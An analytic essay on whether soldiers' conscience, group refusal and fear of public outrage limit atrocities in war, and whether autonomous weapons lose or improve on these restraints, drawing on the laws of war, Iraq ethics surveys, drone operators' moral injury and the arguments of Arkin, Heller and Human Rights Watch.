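# Soldiers' conscience and public outrage as limits on conduct in war, and whether robotic weapons can be given an equivalent

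## What restrains soldiers, and why robotic weapons raise the question

Soldiers at war sometimes hold back from killing people they could kill. Law accounts for part of this restraint, and the rest comes from conscience, the risk that other soldiers will refuse to go along, and the knowledge that the public may find out. Since at least the early 2010s, lawyers, roboticists and human rights groups have argued about what happens to these restraints when a machine chooses the target and fires. Some expect fewer atrocities, meaning grave and deliberate abuses of people whom the laws of war protect, because a machine feels no rage or desire for revenge. Others expect armies to lose a check that has sometimes stopped the worst orders at the last moment.

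### What the laws of war require

The laws of war, which lawyers usually call international humanitarian law, are the international rules on conduct in armed conflict. They bind both sides equally, whoever started the fighting. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, describe them as pragmatic rules for when the ban on using force has already failed and the remaining task is to limit harm and suffering.

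Two of the rules come up often in arguments about robotic weapons. Under the rule of distinction, soldiers may aim attacks at combatants and military objects, never at civilians. A patrol may fire on an enemy machine-gun crew but not on the farmer in the next field, even if he hopes the enemy wins.

Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected incidental harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Suppose an enemy sniper fires from the roof of an apartment block where forty families live. The sniper is a lawful target, and soldiers may shoot him with a rifle, but bringing down the whole building to kill him would break the rule. No formula determines when harm becomes excessive, so somebody has to weigh the harm against the advantage before each attack, based on what is known at the time.

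Both rules limit the use of force, and neither requires a soldier to use it. A soldier who lets an enemy combatant walk away has not broken the laws of war, though he may have disobeyed an order. Shany and Shereshevsky base their case against autonomous weapons on this difference between what the law permits and what a person chooses to do.

### When a soldier must refuse an order

Sergio (2026), in *Fulfilment of duty and unlawful orders*, counts the superior's power to command and the subordinate's duty to obey among the rules armed forces need to be effective. But that duty has a limit. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) teaches soldiers that a superior's order is no defence to a war crime. A soldier who carries out an illegal order is guilty if he knew, or should have known, the circumstances that made it illegal. The ICRC concedes in the same teaching text that this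 is simple to say but much harder for soldiers to act on.

A manifestly unlawful order is one so plainly criminal that a soldier must refuse it and cannot plead obedience as a defence. Examples include orders to shoot prisoners or to fire on a peaceful bystander. Other unlawful orders are harder to recognise. An artillery crew may be given a set of coordinates and told that an ammunition store stands there. If the building is in fact a school, the officer who chose the target may well have committed a crime, but the crew had no way to see that. The duty to refuse is therefore a last safeguard against massacres at close range, but a poor one against careless or disproportionate attacks that look routine to the soldiers carrying them out. It also works only if the soldier who receives the order recognises the crime and has the courage to refuse.

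### Restraints that work alongside the law

A soldier's reluctance to kill, and the guilt he expects to feel afterwards, can stop an attack that the law allows. Philosophers often cite an example from George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War. An enemy soldier jumped out of a trench and ran along the top of it, half-dressed, holding up his trousers with both hands. The laws of war did not protect the man, but Orwell did not shoot. He admitted that he was a poor shot and would probably have missed, but he also did not feel like killing him, and wrote that "a man who is holding up his trousers isn't a 'Fascist'". Michael Walzer retold the story in *Just and Unjust Wars*, and Shany and Shereshevsky take it from him.

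Refusal by many soldiers at once works differently. A commander can replace one soldier who refuses, or order the next man to fire. He cannot easily replace a regiment. The restraint acts on the person giving the orders, who has to ask beforehand whether the troops will obey, and it matters most when a government wants to use its army against its own population. Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, written for the United Nations, raised exactly this worry. He warned that states could use autonomous weapons to suppress demonstrations and domestic enemies, and passed on the remark that robots "do not question their commanders or stage coups d'état". (The remark cuts both ways, since an army that can refuse to massacre a crowd can also overthrow an elected government.)

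Fear of public reaction reaches furthest up the hierarchy. Generals and ministers who expect citizens, allies or voters to learn of a killing have a reason to prevent it, but also a reason to hide it. The American army found it had both reasons after its soldiers massacred villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968. Public feeling also has a place in law. The Martens Clause, which Heyns calls a longstanding and binding rule, invokes "the principle of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience". But people can only be outraged by killings they learn about, so a government loses no votes over a killing that leaves no witness and no record.

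### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Heyns used almost the same words in 2013, as does Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, which dates from 2012. There is still no agreed international definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), although states have discussed such weapons at the United Nations since 2014. They scheduled a further round of talks for November 2026, which Travers (2026), in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, previewed as a possible basis for a treaty.

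The American definition of an autonomous weapon depends on the person's role, not on how sophisticated the machine is. According to *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, a crude sentry gun that fires at anything moving inside its zone qualifies, while an advanced drone that waits for a human decision does not. Military writers describe the degree of human involvement by where the person stands relative to the "loop" of finding a target, deciding and firing.

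| System | Who selects the target | What a person does at the moment of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | A person | Steers the drone and fires or crashes it into the target |
| Decision-support system | Software proposes, a person formally decides | Approves or rejects; a separate weapon carries out the attack |
| Semi-autonomous weapon ("in the loop") | A person, who picks a target or a specific group of targets | Often nothing after launch, as with a fire-and-forget missile |
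| Human-supervised weapon ("on the loop") | The weapon | Watches, and can halt the attack |
| Autonomous weapon ("out of the loop") | The weapon | Nothing |

Public debate often confuses the top and bottom rows. A weapon with nobody on board is not necessarily autonomous, and a piloted drone can involve more people than a rifle does. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Washington think tank CSIS, counts three to six people behind a single drone strike in Ukraine: a pilot, an operator who watches the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to attack. Distance may change how the killing feels to these people, but they can still feel it, and any of them might balk.

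Decision-support systems are the harder case. A person still makes the final decision, but critics worry about automation bias, the tendency to defer to whatever a machine recommends. An officer who approves every suggestion within seconds exercises very little conscience. Shany and Shereshevsky nonetheless see an important moral difference between such software and an autonomous weapon. Bondar and Mande, by contrast, argue that targeting software should itself count as an autonomous weapon once it can select and engage targets without an operator, because the lethal decision then lies in the software rather than in the aircraft.

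How a weapon is classified can depend on policy as much as engineering. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone that the American company Anduril markets as needing only an operator "on the loop". In practice, the company's chief executive said in 2023, an operator must make the final call on each attack. A change of rules could make the same drone an autonomous weapon. The article also describes a case that the existing definitions do not settle. A commander chooses a particular formation of tanks and sends a swarm of drones to attack it, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt them down one by one, it is unclear whether the commander's judgment still covers each attack.

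Many critics want a rule of meaningful human control, under which a person must be able to judge and stop a particular use of force. The phrase is vague, and states have not agreed on it. The American standard is looser. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Congressional Research Service explains that this can mean human decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without manual control over each shot. The policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon is setting up a new command for them. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reported in December on the command's timetable.

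It is uncertain how far such weapons are already in use. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) wrote in September that Russia and Ukraine both fight with semi-autonomous drones, but that fully autonomous ones do not yet dominate the battlefield. Bondar and Mande say in one passage that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy aboard a drone, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. In Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), Gerald Mako reports a Ukrainian drone developer's claim that ten drones cut their communications link and killed Russian soldiers without human oversight in a test around mid-2024. Kyiv has not confirmed the claim.

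### The argument, premise by premise

The case for worrying about the loss of human restraint runs as follows.

1. Soldiers' reluctance, refusal by many soldiers at once and fear of public reaction prevent some atrocities.
2. These restraints depend on a human being at the weapon.
3. A machine lacks them.
4. Therefore replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons removes these restraints, unless somebody designs something to take their place.

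Premise 1 is easy to defend because it requires only that these restraints prevent some atrocities. The dispute is about how many they prevent, and how that number compares with the atrocities soldiers commit out of anger, fear or cruelty. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, whom Shany and Shereshevsky cite on this point, insists that anyone who credits soldiers with compassion must also count the occasions when a soldier showed none and deliberately killed a civilian. Nor can soldiers always be relied on to speak up, since research that *Warfare* summarises suggests that up to 45 percent of soldiers and 60 percent of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Orwell's mercy, however admirable, gives the premise little support because the man he spared was a lawful target, and shooting him would not have been an atrocity.

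Premise 2 is nearly a truism for reluctance and mass refusal, at least if "at the weapon" includes a pilot at a distant screen. It is much less secure for public outrage, because survivors can speak and photographers can take pictures whoever, or whatever, fired. Mako does point out that a drone without a data link may leave no operator log and no video, making an unlawful attack harder to prove and easier to deny. But this is a problem of record-keeping, which does not require a soldier.

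Another objection to premise 2 is that people still write the targeting software and decide where to send the weapon, and they have consciences too. Shany and Shereshevsky admit that it is hard to distinguish a soldier's decision to fire from the decisions of those who program and deploy a machine, if both lead to the same lawful attack. They answer that the soldier can change his mind at the last moment, for any reason or none. An engineer who finished her code two years earlier has no such chance, because she never sees the man holding up his trousers.

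Hardly anyone disputes premise 3 for existing weapons, but people disagree about whether the lack is a fault. In 2005 Gordon Johnson, of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command, presented it as an advantage that robots do not get hungry, are not afraid, do not forget their orders and do not care if someone has just shot the soldier beside them. The UN Human Rights Committee later treated the absence of compassion and judgment as a difficulty under the right to life. Engineers suggest that software might serve the same purpose as conscience, without the machine feeling anything, if it reliably blocked the attacks that a decent soldier would refuse to make. The force of the "unless" in line 4 depends on whether anyone can build such software.

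Even if all its premises are true, the argument does not settle whether robotic weapons would make war worse. Removing soldiers also removes their panic and hatred, and the argument does not measure this benefit or the harm of losing their restraint. Shany and Shereshevsky's objection does not depend on that comparison. They are willing to assume that machines would obey the laws of war better than people do, but they still object because a machine would always use as much force as the law allows. Their concern is for enemy soldiers whom a human being might have spared. Someone who cares only about preventing massacres of civilians could accept their whole argument and still prefer the machine.

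## How the moral cost of killing restrains soldiers, and how often it fails

Killing troubles many of the soldiers who do it, and this can change their conduct at three points. They may hesitate before firing. When they are frightened or angry, their sense of right and wrong may or may not restrain them. Afterwards they may feel guilt, which can make them more careful next time or unwilling to go back. The evidence is very uneven. The best-known figure, on hesitation, is probably worthless. There are better surveys of how soldiers treat civilians under strain, and they suggest that conscience is an unreliable restraint.

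### Reluctance before firing

In *Men Against Fire* (1947), the American journalist and army historian S.L.A. Marshall claimed that no more than 15 to 20 percent of infantrymen in the Second World War fired their weapons in battle. He said this came from group interviews with rifle companies soon after they had fought. He argued that the average healthy man has an "inner and usually unrealized resistance toward killing a fellow man", and will not take a life if he can turn away from the responsibility. He reported that only the crews of machine guns and other shared weapons fought reliably. Marshall believed this had been true throughout history, and earlier armies had missed it because they had no way to collect the data.

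The claim encouraged the American army to train infantrymen to fire more, and Marshall himself reported that more than half of them were firing in Korea. Dave Grossman, a former US Army Ranger and military psychologist, later relied on it in *On Killing*. He argues that the right conditioning raises the number of soldiers who will fight aggressively from a handful to nearly all. Engen (2023), a Canadian military historian, notes in *Killing for Their Country*, an essay first published in 2008, that *On Killing* became required reading at the FBI Academy and part of the curriculum at West Point.

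If Marshall was right, conscience kept four in five riflemen from shooting even at men who were trying to kill them, and armies have since trained much of that restraint away.

There is little reason to think he was right. *S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire* (Chambers, 2003) draws on an interview with Frank Brennan, a lieutenant who escorted Marshall to the front in Korea in 1953. Marshall asked groups of about half a dozen enlisted men what they had seen and done. Brennan thought the method very effective, but Marshall took only sparse, cryptic notes, and who had fired came up incidentally. An army captain who had accompanied Marshall in Europe could not recall him ever asking who had fired. Marshall claimed to have filled some 800 notebooks, but only a few have turned up, and his papers contain no statistical analysis. Chambers concludes that Marshall's figure "was probably a guess".

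*S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire* (Engen, 2011) reports that Marshall, on his first assignment as a combat historian, watched nervous American troops fire at anything that moved at Makin Island in the Pacific in 1943. By his own later account, he decided not to report it because he already believed that the serious problem was too little firing.

Records from other Allied armies don't support him either. Engen read 161 questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers filled in within a few weeks of leaving combat. *Against A Noble Lie* (2021), Book and Sword's review of Engen's book, reports that no officer complained of too little fire. They worried more about men who fired too much. British and Canadian weapons specialists also studied more than 100 rifle companies in north-west Europe, and Engen finds no sign that they came across many men who never fired.

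Even if Marshall counted correctly, he interviewed each company about a single action, so he could not know whether the same men held back every time or different men on different days. A rifleman may also hold his fire for reasons other than mercy. He may be terrified or exhausted, see no target, or not want to give away his position. Canadian instructors taught their men to wait until the enemy was close. In his earlier essay, Engen concludes that the theory of an innate, biological resistance to killing has little support in biology, psychology or military history. He does not claim that everybody can kill, though, and some American wartime reports did complain of men who failed to shoot. Marshall may have noticed real failures to fire in some units and overgeneralized from them to human nature.

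The dispute over Marshall's claims matters less for atrocities than its fame suggests, because he was writing about firefights with armed enemies, and a soldier who shoots back in a firefight may still refuse to shoot a prisoner. More relevant evidence comes from soldiers who had someone harmless in their sights. Enemark's *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury* collects several cases. In Frank Percy Crozier's 1937 memoir, a sniper gives up the work because he feels guilty about killing men who were not threatening him at that moment and who looked, through the telescopic sight, almost close enough to shake hands with. Another First World War sniper was reluctant to shoot a German who was taking a bath. In 1991 some American pilots had misgivings about attacking Iraqi troops who were retreating from Kuwait and could not defend themselves.

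Like Orwell with his half-dressed enemy, these men were reluctant to kill someone who posed no threat. That is encouraging, since the victims of atrocities are usually defenceless too. But the stories are a poor guide to how often soldiers hold back, because a soldier is far more likely to write about a man he spared than about one he shot in the same circumstances. Misgivings also don't always stop soldiers from killing. The pilots attacked the retreating column repeatedly despite theirs.

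### Judgement under pressure

Most fighters already know that they should not harm civilians. *The Roots of Behaviour in War* (Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard, 2004), a study for the Red Cross, drew on a survey of some 15,000 civilians and combatants in 15 war zones, and on questionnaires from about a hundred current or former fighters in each of Bosnia-Herzegovina, Colombia, Georgia and the Republic of the Congo. People in all these places accepted the general principles, but agreement weakened when the researchers asked fighters about harder cases, such as whether they may attack civilians who help the enemy.

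On this account, sadists commit only a small share of violations. Most offenders have ordinary moral standards but switch them off, a process psychologists call moral disengagement. A man tells himself that the end justifies the means, that the victims are less than human, or that they brought it on themselves. In a group, he feels less responsible for what the group does. Under orders, he lets his superior decide what the act means and worries instead about how well he is performing. Explicit criminal orders seem to play a smaller part than one might expect. More often, nobody has clearly forbidden the act, or a superior has implied that he will not object.

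Between late August and early October 2006, a US Army mental health team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq anonymously. The survey, known as MHAT IV, was the fourth of the war and the first to ask about battlefield ethics. About 10 percent of respondents admitted mistreating non-combatants or damaging their property, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*. Forty-one percent of soldiers and 44 percent of Marines thought torture should be allowed if it would save a comrade's life. *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards* (Wood, 2007), an article by the military's own press service, reports that only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of Marines agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect.

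"Mistreatment" here meant stealing from a non-combatant, hitting or kicking one, or needlessly destroying property. It did not include killing, so the 10 percent is not a rate of atrocities. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, break down the soldiers' answers further. Thirteen percent had damaged or destroyed property when it was not necessary, 6 percent had hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily, and 37 percent had insulted or cursed at one. (The 13 percent is hard to square with a total of 10 percent, even after adding the Marines, so neither figure is precise.)

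Soldiers were also reluctant to inform on each other. Only 36 percent said they would report a member of their unit for mistreating a non-combatant, and 44 percent for injuring or killing an innocent one. The encyclopedia *Warfare* implies a higher figure for the latter, 55 percent, but by either figure many soldiers would not commit to reporting a killing. General David Petraeus, then the commander in Iraq, responded with a letter asking his troops to control the emotions that follow a comrade's death and telling them that "we must not let our bonds prevent us from speaking up".

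The army's acting surgeon general, Gale Pollock, said that soldiers who were very angry, had seen heavy combat or showed symptoms of mental illness were nearly twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants as those with little anger. She also defended the troops, saying that although many had said torture was sometimes acceptable, they were not acting on that view. Roughly nine in ten admitted no mistreatment, but it is unclear how much of this was due to conscience, because some of them worked mostly on bases and had little chance to mistreat anyone.

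### What an hour of training can do

A 2007 survey of 2,195 soldiers produced much the same results, and the American general in charge of central Iraq then ordered a training programme for everyone under his command. Each leader taught his direct subordinates, who then taught theirs, until the training had reached every soldier. In sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, soldiers watched short clips from war films, including a scene in *Platoon* in which enraged troops attack villagers, and then discussed them with their own leaders.

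Warner and colleagues compared answers from one brigade of about 3,500 soldiers before and after the training. The first sample came from the 2007 survey. For the second, they picked 500 soldiers at random about three months after the training, and 421 agreed to take part.

| What soldiers reported | Before (397 soldiers) | After (421 soldiers) |
|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed at non-combatants | 29.7% | 20.7% |
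| Damaged or destroyed private property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Saw a unit member mistreat a non-combatant | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| Would report a unit member for mistreating a non-combatant | 36.0% | 58.9% |
| Would report a unit member for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 41.6% | 64.4% |
| Would allow torture to save a soldier's life | 38.8% | 27.3% |

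These are large changes for such a short course, although the fall in hitting and kicking could be due to chance. But every brigade in the division received the training, so there was no control group to show how soldiers would have answered without it. The surveys were also anonymous, so Warner and colleagues could not follow individual soldiers.

They reply, reasonably, that in the wider 2007 survey, soldiers who had spent longer in Iraq behaved worse and were less willing to report a comrade. The second sample had been there longer and had seen more of several kinds of combat, so its answers could have been expected to be worse. But the training had also taught soldiers which answers their commanders wanted. Soldiers risk nothing by saying on an anonymous form that they would report a friend, and the study did not count actual reports. The fall in property damage is harder to dismiss because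 it is based on what soldiers said they had done. Even if every figure is right, more than a third of soldiers still did not say that they would report the killing of an innocent person.

The same data cast doubt on the common excuse that post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) causes misconduct. Soldiers with PTSD symptoms mistreated non-combatants more often, but this link disappeared once Warner and colleagues took combat into account, while combat itself remained a strong predictor. Each extra point on their 45-point scale of combat experiences was associated with about 7 percent higher odds of mistreating a non-combatant, so ten extra points went with roughly double the odds. All 28 soldiers who admitted mistreatment in the second survey had been through some form of combat. Conscience therefore seems to weaken most in the soldiers who see the most combat and so need it most often.

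### Orders or values

The Red Cross has changed its mind about how to act on findings like these. In 2004 Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard argued that the power of groups and superiors leaves combatants without moral autonomy, so there is little point in appealing to their values. They said armies should train combatants properly, give them strict orders and punish those who disobey.

In *The Roots of Restraint in War*, a 2018 follow-up study, Terry and McQuinn openly disagree with this advice. They argue that law alone changes behaviour less than law combined with the values behind it, because a soldier who has made a rule part of his identity will keep to it when nobody is watching. They also object that the 2004 view contradicts court rulings that reject "I was only following orders" as a defence. This objection is weak, since courts may well demand more moral independence than most soldiers have.

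Better evidence comes from the researcher Andrew Bell, who surveyed and interviewed 409 members of the Australian army and 1,030 members of the Philippine army. The threat of punishment under military law strongly influenced these soldiers, particularly officers, but informal norms among comrades and what soldiers called "army values" influenced them more. In one experiment, Bell asked Australians to advise their commander on whether to attack an important bomb-maker in a residential area, where civilians would probably die. Some received no further information. Others learned that the unit's legal officer considered the attack unlawful, that most of the unit considered it unethical, or both. Officers moved furthest against the attack when they heard both objections. Enlisted soldiers moved less, which is a problem because they do much of the shooting.

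Soldiers' answers about a hypothetical bomb-maker may not predict how they would treat a real one, but Bell has also studied conduct in the field, using conflict data from Iraq and Afghanistan. American units whose officers had received more intensive training in restraint used less violence against civilians, even after he controlled for the officers' ability as combat leaders. This is some of the best evidence that moral education affects conduct as well as survey answers. But the study was not an experiment, and officers who go through more demanding ethical training may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

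The two Red Cross studies disagree less than their slogans suggest. Terry and McQuinn's 2018 study still wants the laws of war in military doctrine, training and discipline, and reports that this increases restraint. The studies differ on what restrains soldiers when orders are unclear and no superior is nearby. If restraint came entirely from orders and punishment, an army would lose little by replacing its soldiers with machines that reliably followed the rules. If the 2018 study is right, it would lose more, because some soldiers hold back for reasons that don't come from orders.

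Group values can also make soldiers' conduct worse. Loyalty to comrades is one of the strongest norms in any army, and it produces the silence about misconduct that the Iraq surveys recorded. Australian authorities held 11 formal investigations into hazing and other abuse in their armed forces between 1971 and 2009, and new cases kept appearing. An army that cannot stop this kind of abuse within its own ranks should not be too confident that its soldiers treat strangers well.

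### Guilt afterwards

Moral injury is lasting guilt, shame or loss of trust after doing, witnessing or failing to prevent what one believes is wrong. The term comes from Jonathan Shay's book *Achilles in Vietnam* (1994). Enemark distinguishes it from PTSD, which he traces to a moment of mortal terror. Moral injury comes from what a person thinks of his own conduct. A person can have one without the other. For example, a soldier who accidentally kills a civilian during a lawful attack may be unable to forgive himself even if he was in no danger and broke no rule.

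This makes moral injury hard to measure. It is not a clinical diagnosis, so researchers cannot count cases from medical records. They have to ask people whether they did or saw something that violated their own standards, and how much it still troubles them. The answers depend on those standards, so a scrupulous soldier may report a serious injury over a lawful killing while a brutal one reports none over a murder. A low rate of moral injury in an army could therefore mean either that its soldiers behave well or that they have stopped caring.

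Rates of psychological problems among drone operators are weak evidence of whether they feel guilt. An American military study covering 2003 to 2011 found that drone operators had such problems at about the same rate as pilots of crewed aircraft who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan. Another, of 1,084 US Air Force drone operators, found symptoms of PTSD in 4.3 percent, compared with 10 to 18 percent of military personnel returning from deployment. Enemark reports both results but does not find them reassuring. PTSD is a disorder of terror, and drone operators are in no physical danger, so one would expect few of them to suffer from it, whether or not they feel guilty. Enemark says there is little information on whether they judge themselves harshly, largely because of the secrecy around their work.

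The available evidence is testimony, such as that of Brandon Bryant, who operated the camera and targeting laser on armed American drones from 2007 to 2011. After his first strike, he watched on an infrared screen as a man who had lost part of a leg bled to death and slowly turned the colour of the ground. In a later strike, he and his colleagues followed five men who were carrying explosives through Afghanistan, waited until they were asleep, and killed them. Bryant called this "cowardly murder". When an interviewer asked whether he had PTSD, he said his problem was more one of moral injury.

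Enemark suggests three reasons why such work might hurt drone operators. The first is the lack of danger. Soldiers have traditionally felt entitled to kill partly because they risk being killed, and a drone operator lacks that justification. The second is that he goes home after each shift. An operator at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada can take part in a killing and then drive home to his family in suburban Las Vegas, where ordinary life reminds him that killing is wrong. The third is that he sees the body on camera, perhaps after watching the target's daily life for hours or days.

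Other writers fear the opposite, a "playstation mentality" in which distance and a screen make killing feel unreal. Grossman, too, argued that killing becomes easier with distance, citing bomber crews in the Second World War who never saw the people they burned. Enemark answers that distance made killing easier for those crews because they could not see their victims, whereas drone operators can. He is persuasive about what operators may feel, but he aims to highlight the risk rather than measure it. His witnesses are few, and operators who speak in public may be more troubled than the rest. Other operators reportedly love the work because they are protecting troops on the ground.

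Guilt after a killing can't save the person who died, but it can prevent later deaths if the soldier remembers how the killing felt and holds back, or if he leaves the job. Enemark argues that because a state needs people to fly its armed drones, their unwillingness to become or remain operators limits how much force it can use. The US Air Force has had a chronic shortage of drone crews. Press reports attributed the shortage to stress and fatigue from long shifts, and Enemark offers moral injury only as a possible further cause.

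The logic is sound even if moral injury has so far played a small part. But a shortage of crews is a crude limit, because it reduces justified strikes along with unjustified ones, and a government can respond with better pay or shorter shifts without changing whom it kills. The limit also works by harming the people who do the killing, most of all the conscientious ones.

Guilt also does not reliably make people gentler. Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard describe a spiral in which one violation leads to others. Someone who has done a terrible thing can admit it to himself, or he can decide that the victims deserved it, which makes the next killing easier.

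### When conscience restrains and when it does not

A soldier is more likely to hold back from killing if he can see the other person clearly, has time to think and is in no immediate danger. Hernando Ortega, a US Air Force medical officer, said that drone operators watch people do the same ordinary things the operators do, and that this familiarity can "make it a little difficult to pull the trigger". An operator defending troops under attack has no time to get to know his target and little reason to spare him.

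These conditions help but are not enough. Bryant had a clear view of five sleeping men, plenty of time, and thousands of miles between himself and any danger. He took part anyway and condemned himself later. A soldier also needs to believe that he may refuse, and it helps greatly if the people around him would approve. Bell tested this by telling soldiers that a quarter, half or three-quarters of their comrades opposed an operation that would kill many civilians. Opposition from comrades shifted soldiers towards restraint, but its effect grew less and less once it passed half. A decent minority can therefore influence a unit if its members speak up. People outside the group are freer still to act, like the helicopter crew who protected villagers at My Lai.

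Exhaustion weakens soldiers' moral restraint. During a week-long exercise at Australia's Royal Military College, instructors kept cadets short of food and sleep and then tried to draw them into simulated crimes. Many went along, even though they were future officers and no enemy had hurt their friends. The cadets were shocked when they later heard recordings of what they had done, and said that nothing else had taught them as much.

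Restraint is most likely to fail after a unit has lost someone. The military expert David Kilcullen told Terry and McQuinn that the unit's own leader must repeat the rules of restraint as soon as possible after a death or injury, and that a talk from an army psychologist doesn't work as well. If the leader says nothing, or is as angry as his men, the soldiers' consciences will do little to protect the people in the next village.

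## Whether replacing the soldier removes a check or a danger

A soldier's feelings can lead him to harm civilians or to spare them. After watching a friend die, he may take revenge on the next village, but he may also hold his fire when a frightened boy reminds him of his own son. Hardly anyone denies that an autonomous weapon would feel nothing in either case. The dispute is over whether removing the danger of revenge matters more than losing the restraint.

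### Compassion as a safeguard

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) called for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons, partly because they cannot feel compassion. It argued that soldiers can identify with the civilians in front of them, which makes them less willing to kill, so an army that lets machines decide when to fire gives up a check on killing. Human Rights Watch granted that there was "some merit" in the case for robots that feel no fear or rage, but it still considered human emotion one of the best protections civilians have.

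One of its examples is a child pointing a gun. Shooting the child might be lawful, but a soldier might remember his own children and try to capture the child or advance another way, while a robot might just shoot.

This example helps the other side at least as much. The main reason to shoot an armed child is that the child may be about to kill you, and a robot has no life to lose. It also has no inherent right of self-defence, as *Question autonomous systems is not why but how* points out, and a commander can sacrifice it to protect civilians. He could order it to keep moving forward even if the child shoots at it. The example works against robots only if the robot is guarding people, or if its owner values it above the child, which is a plausible worry because robots can be expensive.

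In another example, a mother runs after her two children, yelling at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier understands that she is afraid and the children are playing. A robot might register one person running towards it and two people with weapons. Human Rights Watch cites researchers who believe that a machine without emotions cannot predict the emotions of others. That doesn't follow, because a doctor can recognise a heart attack without having one. Whether software can recognise a children's game on a real street depends on its sensors and training, and may change as both improve.

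The argument also should not depend on a supposed instinct against killing. Human Rights Watch quotes Armin Krishnan, who wrote a book on military robots and believes that most people would rather die than kill somebody. Engen's research on the Second World War gives little reason to believe this.

The compassion argument depends on cases where the machine would identify everybody correctly, the attack is lawful or somebody has ordered it, and a person would still hold back. Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), thinks these cases give the argument little support. Deliberately killing a civilian is always illegal, so he argues that a legal duty of compassion could only apply to enemy combatants, and no rule requires a soldier to spare a combatant who can still fight.

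This leaves out the civilians whom the law allows soldiers to kill incidentally. A soldier may lawfully fire a rocket at a sniper's window even if it will probably kill the woman in the next room, as long as the harm is not excessive. If he cannot bring himself to fire, his compassion gives her protection that the law does not.

Heller's argument is stronger for accidents. He cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70 percent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused 50 percent of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. Compassion cannot stop a soldier from killing a farmer he mistakes for a gunman. If machines became better at identifying people, they might save more civilians by avoiding such mistakes than soldiers save by being merciful. But better identification would not prevent massacres, because those are deliberate.

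Heller cites a list of 20 places where armed groups or governments were each deliberately killing more than 1,000 civilians a year, and concludes that soldiers seem far more likely to carry out illegal orders than to disobey them. The figures cannot show this, because a soldier who disobeys by quietly aiming high leaves no evidence to count alongside the bodies from a massacre. Some of the killers were also presumably carrying out their leaders' policy. A government that wants civilians dead will not buy robots that refuse to kill them, so comparing its soldiers with a machine that obeys the law is not useful.

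Heller also calls the compassion argument anachronistic, since most modern killing happens at a distance and a bombardier at 25,000 feet cannot see the faces of the people below. He is right about bombers and long-range rockets, but he extends the point to drone operators, whose targets he describes as little more than "moving smudges" on a screen. That description does not fit the experience of Brandon Bryant, a drone operator who watched one of his targets bleed to death.

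### Machines that need not be afraid

Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), argues that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Arkin is a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and the US Army helped fund his work. He thinks robots would only need to behave better than humans, which he considers a low standard, and he does not expect them to be perfect.

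Besides the army's survey in Iraq, Arkin cites a study of Vietnam in which all the men who had been in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8 percent of those in light combat had seen atrocities or had taken part in murdering non-combatants. (The study counts witnesses and participants together, so we can't tell how many men took part.) Oddly, he also relies on Marshall's claim that few soldiers fired their weapons. That claim was probably a guess, and if it were true it would hurt Arkin's case, because replacing men who can't bring themselves to shoot with machines that always can would mean more killing.

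Arkin's best argument concerns self-defence. When a car speeds towards a checkpoint at dusk, the soldier on duty has a few seconds to decide whether the driver is a suicide bomber or a man rushing his wife to hospital. If he waits to find out, he may die. A robot could wait, because its owner would lose only a machine. Arkin therefore expects robots to hold their fire in doubtful cases where soldiers tend to shoot first.

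Robots would also not panic or take revenge. Arkin adds that they could avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information into what they already believe. Some researchers think this is partly why an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Arkin also argues that robots may get better sensors than human eyes and ears, and that they can combine information from many sources faster. Finally, a robot working alongside soldiers could observe them and report abuses. This might be one of its more useful functions, since few soldiers say they would report a comrade.

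Arkin's own account of why civilians die suggests that replacing soldiers with robots would remove only some of the causes. He lists a dozen ways of thinking that lead people to kill civilians, and says that these are alien to artificial intelligence. A robot would be free of some of them, such as revenge and the lust for power. But the list also includes ethnic cleansing, forcing a population to comply, and removing people who might take up arms later. These are more often the aims of commanders than the passions of individual soldiers, and commanders can pursue them with robots.

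Better conduct in each attack also doesn't guarantee fewer deaths. Suppose a robot's attack is half as likely as a soldier's to wrongly kill civilians. If robots are so quick and cheap that the army attacks ten times as many targets, five times as many attacks will wrongly kill civilians.

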